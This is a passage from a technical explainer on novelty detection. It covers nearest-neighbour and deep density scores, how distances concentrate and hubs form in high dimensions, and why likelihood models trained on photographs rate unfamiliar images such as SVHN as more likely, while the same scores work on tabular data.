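4. If the density hardly changes within the ball, the mass is about p(x) times the volume. Dividing gives p(x) ≈ k / (n V rᵈ).

The negative logarithm of this estimate is d ln r + ln(nV/k). Since d, n, V and k are the same for every input, this score rises whenever r rises. Ranking inputs by low estimated density therefore gives the same order as ranking them by k-nearest-neighbour distance, and so the same AUROC and FPR95. In the earlier example with k = 2, the reading 0.8 has r = 0.6 and an estimated density of 2 / (8 × 2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.21, while 18 has r = 4 and a density of about 0.03, so 18 ranks as more novel by either score.

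Järve and colleagues describe neighbour and Mahalanobis scores as stand-ins for a density. A distance method therefore also assumes that novel inputs are uniformly distributed, even though its user never writes down a density. The local outlier factor ranks inputs differently because it divides by the density around the neighbours.

In one dimension, the estimate falls off so slowly far from the data that its integral is infinite, so it is not a proper density, though this does not affect the ranking of inputs. The estimate also relies on the density being nearly constant within the ball. This requires close neighbours, and the number of examples needed to have them grows very quickly with d.

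### Deep models that output a likelihood

Neural networks can represent much more complicated densities than a sum of bumps. Four kinds of network assign an image a log-likelihood or a lower bound on it. Developers train all four only on familiar images, maximizing the average log-likelihood of those images or the average bound.

An autoregressive model predicts an image one colour value at a time, in a fixed order. It uses the chain rule of probability:

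p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1})

For each value, the network takes the earlier values as input and returns a probability for each of the 256 possible levels. Suppose an image has three black-or-white pixels, and the model gives their colours probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying these gives the model's exact probability for the image, 0.045, which is 4.47 bits, or 1.49 bits per dimension. The third pixel contributes 3.32 of those bits because the model gave the other colour a probability of 0.9. Many of these networks can score all the pixels of an existing image at once, because the earlier values are already known, but they have to generate a new image one value at a time.

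A variational autoencoder assumes that each image x comes from a shorter list of hidden numbers z, drawn from a standard Gaussian p(z). A decoder network turns z into a distribution over images, p(x | z). The likelihood of an image is the average of p(x | z) over every possible z, which is too expensive to compute. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes a distribution q(z | x) of hidden numbers that could plausibly have produced the image. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

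ln p(x) ≥ E[ln p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where E is the average over z drawn from q. The first term measures how well the decoder reproduces the image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's proposal is from the standard Gaussian.

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and the gap between them can differ from one image to the next. If two images have log-likelihoods of −100 and −105, and gaps of 10 and 2, the bounds are −110 and −107, so the less likely image looks more familiar. Averaging over many draws of z inside the logarithm tightens the bound but takes more computation per image.

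A normalizing flow avoids the gap by using an invertible network f, which turns each image x into a point z = f(x) with the same number of dimensions. Training makes these points look like draws from a standard Gaussian. To find the density at x, take a tiny region around it with volume δ. The network maps this region to one with volume |det J| δ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and its determinant gives the factor by which f expands or shrinks volume. No probability is lost on the way, so the two regions have the same mass:

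p(x) δ = p_Z(f(x)) |det J| δ

Here p_Z is the standard Gaussian density. Cancelling δ and taking logarithms gives the change-of-variables formula:

ln p(x) = ln p_Z(f(x)) + ln |det J|

The second part is the volume term. An image can get a high likelihood either because the network maps it close to the centre of the Gaussian or because the network strongly expands the space around it. The volume term also explains why taking a logarithm reversed the order of two densities in the pressure example.

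Computing a general determinant for 3,072 dimensions takes billions of operations, so flows use layers whose determinants are easy to compute. A common design splits the input into two halves, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and replaces b with b × exp(s(a)) + t(a), where s and t are ordinary neural networks. The logarithm of the determinant is then the sum of the outputs of s. The layer is also easy to invert, because s(a) and t(a) can be recomputed from the unchanged a. The next layer splits the values differently, so that every value eventually changes.

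A flow fits a continuous density, but pixel levels are whole numbers, so the density could become arbitrarily high in narrow spikes at those numbers. Developers prevent this by adding random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value before training.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Järve and colleagues describe a version trained by mixing each example with Gaussian noise in varying proportions and having the network predict the noise. Averaging the squared prediction errors over the noise levels gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, much like the one in a variational autoencoder.

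The same network can also give the likelihood. Its predictions define a smooth, deterministic path that takes an input step by step to what looks like pure noise. The log-likelihood is the log-density of the end point under the Gaussian plus the change in volume accumulated along the path, so this is a flow with very many small steps. Järve and colleagues, who work with a classifier's learned features rather than pixels, use 50 steps and estimate the volume change with random vectors. They call the result exact up to numerical accuracy. They also try a score that leaves out the volume change, reasoning that an unfamiliar input should end up in a less dense part of the Gaussian.

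"Exact" in all these cases refers to the density that the model defines. A flow can compute its own density at an image to many decimal places, and that value can still be far from the density of the data.

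## What happens to distances and density estimates as dimensions are added?

As the number of dimensions grows, estimating a density takes many more examples, and the distances between points become nearly equal. People call both problems the "curse of dimensionality", a phrase from the mathematician Richard Bellman. The two problems affect a novelty detector differently, and in some cases extra dimensions make detection easier.

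### How many examples a density estimate needs

Estimating the density at a point means counting the training examples nearby, and in many dimensions there are hardly any. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (Peng, Gui and Wu, 2024) illustrates this with ten examples. If one measurement is divided into four intervals, each interval holds 2.5 examples on average. Two measurements make 16 cells with an average of 0.625 examples each, and three make 64 cells with 0.156. A small colour image in the CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072 values. Splitting each value only into dark and bright makes 2^3,072 cells, for 50,000 training images.

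An estimator can count over a wider neighbourhood, but this blurs the density. For a kernel estimate, the trade-off works as follows:

1. A bump of width h averages the density over a region of about that width. If the density has smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives that exist and stay bounded), a suitable kernel makes a squared error from blurring proportional to h^(2s).
2. The number of examples under the bump is proportional to n hᵈ, so chance fluctuations add a squared error proportional to 1/(n hᵈ).
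3. Widening the bump increases the blurring and reduces the fluctuations. The best compromise is h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), where both errors shrink at the same rate.

The total squared error is then proportional to

n^(−2s/(2s+d))

No estimator can achieve a faster rate if the density is known only to be smooth, a classical result in statistics. With s = 2, halving the squared error takes 2^((4+d)/4) times as many examples. That is 2.4 times as many in one dimension, about 11 times as many in ten, and 2^769 (roughly 10²³¹) times as many in 3,072.

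The rate leaves out a constant, so it does not give the actual number of examples needed. Silverman's 1986 textbook, *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, gives numbers for a simple case, where the true density is a standard Gaussian and the estimate uses Gaussian bumps of the best possible width. Estimating the density at the centre with an average squared error below 10% of its squared true value takes 4 examples in one dimension, 19 in two, 768 in five and about 842,000 in ten.

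Anyone can check these figures, because the error has an exact formula. With u = h², the relative squared error is

(1 − (1 + u)^(−d/2))² + (1/n) [(u(u + 2))^(−d/2) − (1 + u)^(−d)]

The first part comes from blurring and the second from chance. Finding the smallest n for which some u brings the total down to 0.1 reproduces all four figures. By the same formula, eight dimensions need about 43,700 examples and nine need about 187,000, so 50,000 would be enough in eight dimensions but not in nine.

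These numbers apply to methods that assume only smoothness. A single Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has about 4.7 million means, variances and covariances, and the CIFAR-10 training images contain about 154 million values, so there is enough data to fit one, but images do not follow a Gaussian distribution. Deep density models also assume much more than smoothness. Many apply the same local pattern detectors everywhere in the image. Such assumptions allow them to fit familiar images well, but nobody can tell from the training data alone whether the assumptions hold for unfamiliar ones.

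High dimension also turns small errors in distance into large errors in density. The nearest-neighbour estimate of the density is proportional to 1/rᵈ, where r is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour and d is the number of dimensions. If r is 1% too large and d is 3,072, the estimated density is too small by a factor of 1.01^3,072, or about 2 × 10¹³.

An error that all inputs share does not change the ranking, because it adds the same constant to every score. Errors that vary between inputs can swap two inputs whose neighbour distances differ by less than 1%, and in high dimensions a large share of pairs differ by that little.

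### Why distances become nearly equal

Suppose two independent samples come from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. Their difference has variance 2 in each coordinate, so their squared distance is 2d on average. Its standard deviation is √(8d), which grows more slowly than 2d because high values in some coordinates offset low values in others. The distance itself is therefore about √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1 however large d is.

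In 3,072 dimensions, two samples are therefore 78.4 apart, give or take 1. For a typical new sample, the nearest of 50,000 training examples would be about 75 away and the farthest about 82. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, drew 10,000 such distances in 300 dimensions. Most were around 25, and none was below 20.

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a much more general result. They fix the number of training examples, which all come independently from one distribution, and choose the new input independently of them. Let D be the distance from the new input to one training example. If, for some p > 0,

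Var(D^p / E[D^p]) → 0

as the dimension grows, then for every ε > 0 the probability that the farthest example is at most (1 + ε) times as far away as the nearest one approaches 1.

The proof uses the ratio D^p / E[D^p], which always has mean 1. If its variance vanishes as d grows, the ratio must approach 1. This holds for every training example, including the nearest and the farthest. In the Gaussian case with p = 2, the variance is 8d / (2d)² = 2/d, which vanishes.

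Beyer and colleagues show that the condition can hold even when every coordinate is correlated with every other. It also holds when the coordinates are independent but the variance of the i-th one shrinks as 1/i, so that later coordinates contribute less to the distance. It fails when each point's coordinates are all equal, because the data then lie on a line.

It also matters that the number of examples is fixed. If the data are random corners of a cube, distances concentrate badly, but neighbours become meaningful again once there are nearly as many examples as corners. A cube in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, which is too many for this to help with images.

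The theorem describes a limit, so Beyer and colleagues ran simulations to see how soon the effect appears, using a million uniformly distributed points and 1,000 query points. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest. This ratio had fallen by a factor of about a million at ten dimensions, and at 20 it was about 4. Data with correlated coordinates behaved almost identically. For points on a two-dimensional plane, the ratio stayed the same as for two-dimensional data, however many coordinates described them.

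Concentration helps explain why search trees save little time in ten or more dimensions. When all distances are similar, few boxes are clearly far enough away to skip. Beyer and colleagues found from published results that reading through all the data was often faster at ten dimensions.

It is less obvious that concentration harms detection itself. In *CFOF*, Angiulli (2019) reports proofs that the standard distance-based and density-based outlier scores concentrate, meaning their standard deviation becomes small relative to their mean. The scores concentrate more slowly when the data have heavy tails. Angiulli argues that concentration makes scores hard to interpret and leaves no clear gap between outliers and ordinary points.

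But AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 70 from every distance in the Gaussian example would restore most of the contrast without changing any decision. Peng and colleagues also show that the absolute gap between the nearest and farthest points does not vanish for the Euclidean distance, even though the relative gap does. A detector therefore fails only if the difference between novel and familiar inputs is small compared with the remaining spread of about 1.

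### Hubs and antihubs

The differences that remain between distances depend heavily on how far each point lies from the centre of the data. As a result, a few central points become nearest neighbours of very many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call these points hubs. For each point, they count how many other points have it among their k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k, so if some points appear in hundreds of neighbour lists, many others, which they call antihubs, must appear in few or none.

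They measured this by the skewness of the counts, using 10,000 random points and k = 5. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few values are far above the average. For Gaussian data it was 0.12 in three dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. For uniform data it rose from 0.12 to 5.4 over the same range.

The Gaussian case shows how hubs arise. Samples lie at a distance of about √d from the centre, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. When d is large, a point two standard deviations closer to the centre than average is also closer to the other points, by about 1 on average. This difference is small relative to the typical distance between samples, 78.4, but larger than the typical spread in the distances from one sample to the others, which is about 0.9. By a rough calculation for very large d, with 10,000 points and k = 5, this point appears in about 44 neighbour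 lists, while a point at the average distance from the centre appears in about 0.3. In data with several clusters, hubs tend to lie near the centre of each cluster.

As dimensions are added, a detector that uses neighbour distances gives high novelty scores to familiar inputs that lie slightly farther out than average. Radovanović and colleagues measured the distances from points to their fifth-nearest neighbours in uniform data, which contain no real outliers. The gap between the largest and smallest of these distances widened as they added dimensions. They call the points that get high scores as a result "artificial" outliers.

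Antihubs matter most when someone searches a finished dataset for its strangest items. A novelty detector whose threshold is set on held-out familiar inputs still flags only about 5% of familiar inputs, because the held-out set contains similar antihubs. But the threshold has to be high enough to accept most of those antihubs, so the detector catches only novel inputs that are at least as far away.

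Novel inputs closer to the centre than the training data are a more serious problem. In 3,072 dimensions, the centre of the Gaussian is about 55 from almost every training example, while a familiar input is about 75 from its nearest training example. The centre therefore gets a more familiar k-nearest-neighbour score than any real sample, although practically no samples fall near it.

Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, study this asymmetry in a measure of image generators. The measure accepts a generated image if it lies close enough to at least one real example, where "close enough" is the distance from that example to its own k-th neighbour. Suppose the real examples lie on a sphere of radius R in many dimensions:

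- Almost any two examples are about √2 R apart, so each one accepts everything within about that distance.
- A generated point at radius r is about √(R² + r²) from nearly every example.
- This is less than √2 R whenever r is less than R, and more whenever r is greater.

The measure therefore accepts nearly every point inside the sphere, even those far from the surface, and rejects nearly every point outside it. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed prove this for spheres, as long as the number of examples grows slower than exponentially with the dimension. They also report the same asymmetry in experiments on CelebA and CIFAR-10 images.

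Their fix adds a second check, which draws a neighbourhood around each generated image and tests whether it contains a real one. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the other generated images, so a detector that must judge each input alone can't use this fix.

Other repairs change how the detector measures closeness. *scikit-hubness*, a software package by Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer (2019), includes several that reduce hubs, such as local scaling, which adjusts each distance by how far the two points are from their own neighbours. Angiulli's score, CFOF, measures how long the data points' neighbour lists must be before the input appears in a given fraction of them. He proves that this score does not concentrate. In the limit of many dimensions, it depends only on a point's distance from the centre of the data, and he treats larger distances as more abnormal. It should therefore also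 miss inputs that are too close to the centre.

### When extra dimensions help

Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, object that the term "curse of dimensionality" lumps different problems together. They distinguish the concentration of distances from the problem of irrelevant attributes hiding the relevant ones.

Suppose the novel inputs follow the same Gaussian as the familiar ones, except that every coordinate is higher by δ standard deviations. This adds dδ² to the average squared distance from a training example. Without the shift, the squared distance has a standard deviation of √(8d), so the shift raises the average by δ²√(d/8) of these standard deviations, which grows with d. In 3,072 dimensions, a shift of 0.23 standard deviations per coordinate is enough to raise the average squared distance by one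 standard deviation of the squared distance.

If only one coordinate shifts, by t standard deviations, the squared distance grows by t² on average, while the other coordinates contribute only noise. To move the squared distance by one of its own standard deviations in 3,072 dimensions, t² must reach √(8 × 3,072) ≈ 157, so t must be about 12.5.

The table gives the approximate AUROC for both kinds of novelty, using the distance to one random training example as the score.

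| Novel inputs | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate shifted by 0.5 standard deviations | 0.57 | 0.72 | above 0.999 |
| One coordinate shifted by 4 standard deviations | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

Distances concentrate equally in both rows. Detection improves in one because each added coordinate carries some evidence, and gets worse in the other because each one adds only noise.

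A detector that used only the shifted coordinate would have an AUROC of about 0.995 in the second case. But we cannot tell from the training data which coordinate a future novelty will affect. One compromise is to score each input by its largest deviation in any single coordinate. In 3,072 dimensions, this raises the AUROC for the one-coordinate shift from 0.53 to a little under 0.8, but it lowers the AUROC for the shift in every coordinate to about the same value.

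Most real cases presumably fall between these extremes. If 157 of the 3,072 coordinates (about 5%) shift by one standard deviation each, the squared distance moves by one unit of noise. As long as the share of relevant coordinates stays fixed, adding coordinates makes the shift easier to detect, because the evidence grows in proportion to d and the noise only to √d. If the number of relevant coordinates stays fixed instead, each added coordinate contributes only noise and makes the shift harder to detect.

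Powell (2022), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality*, found something similar in clustering. He tested 24 indices that analysts use to choose the number of clusters, nearly all of them based on Euclidean distances, on synthetic data with up to 350 dimensions. When the clusters were Gaussian and well separated, all but one index kept or gained sensitivity as the dimension grew, even though the distances concentrated. Many also still worked when he added noise. The separation between his clusters grew with the number of dimensions, so this is evidence about novelty spread over many coordinates, but only weak evidence about a small defect in one corner of an image.

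### Intrinsic dimension and measured data

The number of coordinates overstates the problem when the coordinates depend on each other, as in a photograph, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data really vary.

Counting neighbours gives an estimate of the data's intrinsic dimension. If data fill an m-dimensional surface evenly, doubling the radius of a small ball multiplies the number of examples inside it by 2^m. For instance, if 10 examples lie within a distance of 1 from a point and 80 within a distance of 2, the count has grown eightfold, so m is about 3.

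When the data lie on a smooth m-dimensional surface, the error rate of a density estimate depends on m instead of the full dimension d. With m = 12, halving the squared error takes 16 times as many examples instead of 2^769 times as many, and a 1% error in a neighbour distance changes the density estimate by 13%.

Distances concentrate less as well, although for them the size of the variation in each direction also matters. If a Gaussian has variances λ₁, …, λ_d along its main directions, its squared distances have the same relative spread as those of a standard Gaussian with

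(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

dimensions. Suppose ten of 3,072 directions have a variance of 100 and the rest have 0.01. The formula gives about 10.6, so distances vary about as much as in eleven dimensions. If a developer divides each direction by its standard deviation, as the Mahalanobis distance does, the result goes back up to 3,072, because the quiet directions then count as much as the others.

Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, prove a converse to the theorem of Beyer and colleagues and apply it to data in which a few hidden factors influence all the coordinates. Brightness is such a factor if every pixel in an image equals the image's overall brightness plus independent noise with variance 1. The squared distance between two images, divided by the number of pixels, is then about 2 if they are equally bright and about 6 if their brightness differs by 2. Adding pixels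 does not bring these values closer together.

Both hubs and concentration seem to occur in real data, but less strongly than the number of coordinates implies. Radovanović and colleagues examined 50 datasets and found neighbour counts skewed towards hubs in 48 of them. This skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension. An ovarian cancer dataset with 15,154 coordinates had an estimated intrinsic dimension below ten and a skewness of only 0.76.

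They also shuffled each measurement's values among the examples, which preserves the distribution of each measurement but destroys the relations between them. For a set of handwritten digits described by 240 pixel values, with an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 12, shuffling raised the skewness from 1.0 to 3.1. The skewness rose similarly for most of the other high-dimensional datasets, which is good evidence that dependence between coordinates weakens the effect.

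Beyer and colleagues studied the colour distributions of about 13,500 images, reduced to 64 dimensions. For 15% of queries, at least half the dataset lay within three times the distance to the nearest neighbour. With the distance to the tenth neighbour instead, the same was true for 50% of queries. The distances differed far less, relative to one another, than they would in two or three dimensions, but they were still far from equal.

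Nielsen and colleagues computed Euclidean distances between the internal representations of five language models. They generally found hubs that reflected no real similarity, but the distances did not always concentrate. A developer who checks only whether distances are nearly equal could therefore miss a hub problem.

Intrinsic dimension can itself be hard to estimate. Beyer and colleagues tried to measure a related quantity, the fractal dimension, on two real datasets by dividing the space into cells. After a single split along each coordinate, most occupied cells held only one point, so the method could not produce an estimate. The same method gave 1.6 for artificial data with 100 coordinates and a true dimension of 2. They took the failure on the real datasets as a sign that those datasets were inherently high-dimensional, but acknowledged that the data might not be fractal.

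## On which data does the likelihood score fail, and on which does it work?

Density models trained on photographs often give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. This rarely happens with tables of measurements. Models trained on text usually give unfamiliar passages a lower likelihood than familiar ones, but the likelihood is much better for detecting some kinds of novelty than others.

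### The 2018 experiments on images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues used modern networks to test Bishop's old proposal that low likelihood indicates novelty. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and scored test images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The house numbers in SVHN scored about one bit per dimension less than the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, which means that Glow gave them a higher likelihood, the opposite of what the proposal predicts. The unfamiliar images also received a higher likelihood when the researchers trained Glow on the clothing in Fashion-MNIST and tested it on the handwritten digits in MNIST.

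| Images scored | Flow trained on CIFAR-10 | Flow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| **Unfamiliar dataset (SVHN or MNIST)** | **2.389** | **1.833** |
| A constant image | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

These are averages in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the gap of 1.075 comes to about 3,300 bits in favour of the house numbers. A Fashion-MNIST image has only 784 values, and the gap there is about 880 bits. The CIFAR-10 flow scores its own training images only about 240 bits better than CIFAR-10 test images, so it rates house numbers as far more likely than the data it was trained on.

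Histograms show the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few extreme images did not cause the result. Nalisnick and colleagues used a smaller Glow than the published one, but it fitted CIFAR-10 almost as well, at 3.46 bits per dimension against 3.35 for the published model.

A flow can score an unfamiliar dataset as familiar without modelling it well. A flow trained on SVHN gave house-number images from the SVHN test set 2.057 bits per dimension. The CIFAR-10 flow needs about 1,000 more bits per image for the same test set, but it still gives those images a much higher likelihood than it gives CIFAR-10 images.

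The constant images, uniform grey for the CIFAR-10 flow and solid black for the Fashion-MNIST flow, had the highest likelihood of all, and random noise had by far the lowest. This agrees with the earlier argument that low density is the right score for detecting static. A developer who tested a density model only on noise would therefore conclude that it worked perfectly.

### Which images fail, and in which direction

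Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained Glow on the faces in CelebA and tested it on SVHN. When they trained it on ImageNet, it gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet. The difference was large for SVHN and modest for the two CIFAR sets.

The reversal disappears when the two datasets swap roles. A flow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than SVHN images, as it should, and a flow trained on MNIST does the same with Fashion-MNIST.

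Average likelihoods don't show how often a detector would go wrong, but two papers report the AUROC. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) repeats the experiment with Glow. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses a newer continuous flow, in which a network learns the velocity that carries a point from noise to an image. Both use the plain likelihood as the score.

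| Trained on | OOD images | Glow | Continuous flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.072 | 0.105 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.154 | 0.179 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.509 | 0.496 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.748 | 0.728 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.985 | 0.999 |

The two kinds of flow agree closely on every pair. At an AUROC of 0.105, a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepts at least 89% of the house numbers.

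The likelihood score barely distinguishes some pairs of similar datasets. Kim and colleagues' Glow reached only 0.526 when they trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-100, and 0.486 the other way round, both close to chance.

How researchers resize the images can also determine the result. CelebA photographs are larger than CIFAR-10 images, so researchers have to shrink one set or enlarge the other, and enlarging images blurs them. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on this pair was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Bomatter and colleagues therefore shrank CelebA to 32 by 32 pixels.

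They also scored CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, which shows more precisely what raises or lowers the likelihood:

- All four kinds of added noise gave an AUROC of 1.00.
- Frost gave 0.81 and spatter 0.77.
- JPEG compression gave 0.45 and fog 0.33.
- Motion blur and defocus each gave 0.26, and zoom blur and Gaussian blur each gave 0.20.
- Reduced contrast gave 0.19.

The average over all 19 was 0.59, but this combines very different results. The score detects noise perfectly, yet it ranks most blurred images as more familiar than sharp ones. The exception is a blur that imitates frosted glass, which scored 0.84. Missing a blur is harmless in some benchmarks, which count a blurred dog as in-distribution, but it is a serious fault in a system meant to notice a camera drifting out of focus.

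### The type of model makes little difference

To check whether the failure was specific to flows, Nalisnick and colleagues repeated the tests with an autoregressive model, PixelCNN, and with variational autoencoders. Both gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, and MNIST a higher likelihood than Fashion-MNIST. The failure therefore occurs in models that compute their scores very differently. PixelCNN predicts one value at a time and has no volume term, and a variational autoencoder gives only a lower bound on the likelihood.

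Others found similar failures at about that time. Nalisnick and colleagues report that Choi and Jang independently observed the reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN with Glow. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found that PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, could not reliably detect outliers. They reduced the problem by showing the model examples of outliers during training, but a novelty detector has no such examples in the basic form of the task.

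Nalisnick and colleagues tracked the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and SVHN while Glow trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN's likelihood was higher throughout, so stopping the training early would not have helped.

Averaging the densities that five Glow models, trained from different random starting weights, gave each image hardly changed the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 either. This is unsurprising because an average of five densities is at least one-fifth of the largest, so the combined log-likelihood can be at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, below the highest of the five. Averaging could have closed a gap of 3,300 bits only if all five models had given SVHN images a low likelihood.

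Choi and Jang proposed a different combination, subtracting the variance of the models' log-likelihoods from their mean, so that an image scores as more novel when the models disagree on it. When Bomatter and colleagues tried this with five continuous flows, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.105 to 0.332, which is still worse than chance. For a model trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.980 to 0.745.

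The volume term in a flow's likelihood was an obvious possible cause of the failure, so Nalisnick and colleagues examined it separately from the Gaussian term. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as it should be, but the volume term was so much higher for SVHN that the total likelihood was higher too.

They then trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. Its coupling layers shift values without scaling them, and its remaining layers expand the space by an amount that depends on the network's weights but not on the image. SVHN still scored higher than the training photographs. Differences in score then depend only on how far each transformed image lies from the centre of the Gaussian, so this flow must have placed house numbers closer to the centre, on average, than those photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximation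 for such flows in which the gap comes from the smaller variance of SVHN's pixels.

Newer models, including the continuous flow from 2026, still show the effect. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) shows that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 images also gives SVHN the higher likelihood. The paper uses a diffusion model because this type fits data very flexibly. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) calls likelihood-based models "surprisingly brittle" at this task and scores an image by how far its likelihood lies from the average in either direction.

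### Tables of measurements

The evidence for the likelihood score is much more favourable on tabular data. In 2020, Kirichenko and colleagues examined two tabular datasets with normalizing flows. The likelihoods of familiar and anomalous rows overlapped considerably, although the anomalies scored lower on average. Kim and colleagues object that overlap alone proves little, because every detector with an AUROC below 1 produces some overlap. They asked whether the likelihood does worse than other detectors on the same data.

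They used all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public benchmark, to avoid picking favourable ones. For each dataset, they trained a flow on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. They compared the flow's likelihood score with 13 rival detectors, six classical and seven based on deep learning, and averaged the results over ten runs.

The flow had the highest mean AUROC, at 0.858. The next best method, a deep model from 2025, reached 0.836, the local outlier factor 0.817 and a one-class support vector machine 0.656. The flow ranked first or second on 40% of the datasets and ninth or lower on only 6%.

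The only reversal, meaning an AUROC below 0.5, was on the yeast dataset, where the flow scored 0.465. Eight of the 13 other methods also scored below 0.5 there, and the best reached only 0.63, so the dataset seems hard for every method. On four other datasets the flow scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

### How Kim and colleagues define a failure

Kim and colleagues say that a density model shows a "counterintuitive" failure on a dataset if two conditions hold:

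1. The share of rivals with a higher AUROC than the density model exceeds a limit β.
2. The smallest lead among those better rivals exceeds a limit γ.

Their example of such a failure is CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where Glow scores below 0.1 while other detectors exceed 0.9. They tried β from 8/13 to 12/13 and γ from 0.3 to 0.6, but none of the 47 tabular datasets met both conditions, even when they lowered γ to 0.002.

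A flow can very easily avoid meeting the second condition, because it only takes one better method with a small lead. Suppose a flow has an AUROC of 0.05, twelve competing methods have 0.95 and a thirteenth has 0.06. The smallest lead is 0.01, so the flow does not count as failing under the definition, although it ranks almost every pair in the wrong order. On yeast, seven methods did better than the flow, the weakest of them by only 0.0002.

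The conclusion does not depend on this condition. Kim and colleagues also found that no rival beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any dataset. Since only one AUROC fell below 0.5, this is good evidence that the severe reversals seen in images are rare in ordinary tables.

### Fewer dimensions, or weaker correlation?

Kim and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. One is that most ADBench datasets have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Their argument starts from the average log-likelihood of familiar inputs minus that of novel inputs. If the density model is perfect, this gap equals

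KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P)

Here P is the distribution of familiar inputs and Q is the distribution of novel ones. The divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P and is never negative. The entropy H is the average negative log-likelihood of a distribution's samples under its own density, so it is higher when the samples are more spread out. If the entropy of P exceeds the entropy of Q by more than the divergence, the gap is negative, and novel inputs look more familiar on average than the familiar ones.

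If the coordinates are independent, all three terms are sums over the coordinates, so a small disadvantage in each coordinate adds up. In the earlier case, familiar values have variance 1 and novel values variance 1/2, both with mean 0. Per coordinate, the divergence is about 0.10 and the entropy difference is −0.35, so the gap is −0.25. Even with an exactly correct density, the AUROC is 0.39 in one dimension, 0.14 in ten and below 0.001 in a hundred.

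If the novel values have variance 2 instead, the AUROC rises from 0.61 in one dimension to 0.86 in ten and above 0.999 in a hundred. Adding dimensions amplifies whatever difference each coordinate contributes, in either direction, so it can't by itself explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns high likelihood to SVHN images.

To test the argument on images, Kim and colleagues used independent component analysis, which re-expresses each image as a list of approximately independent numbers, and trained flows on shorter and shorter lists. These are the AUROCs of the likelihood:

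| Trained on | OOD images | 1,024 numbers | 256 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

Both the failures and the successes become less extreme as the dimension falls, as predicted. But the three failing pairs still score below 0.5 with only 30 numbers per image, and many tables have at least that many columns. On the largest ADBench dataset, which covers internet advertisements and has 1,555 columns, the likelihood reaches 0.875. So low dimension does not always prevent a reversal, and the score can work in high dimensions.

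Shrinking the images themselves had a larger effect. With Glow, reducing them from 32 by 32 to 16 by 16 pixels raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.07 to 0.36. At 8 by 8 pixels, the AUROC for CelebA against SVHN rose above 0.5. But shrinking also removes fine texture, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of dimensions.

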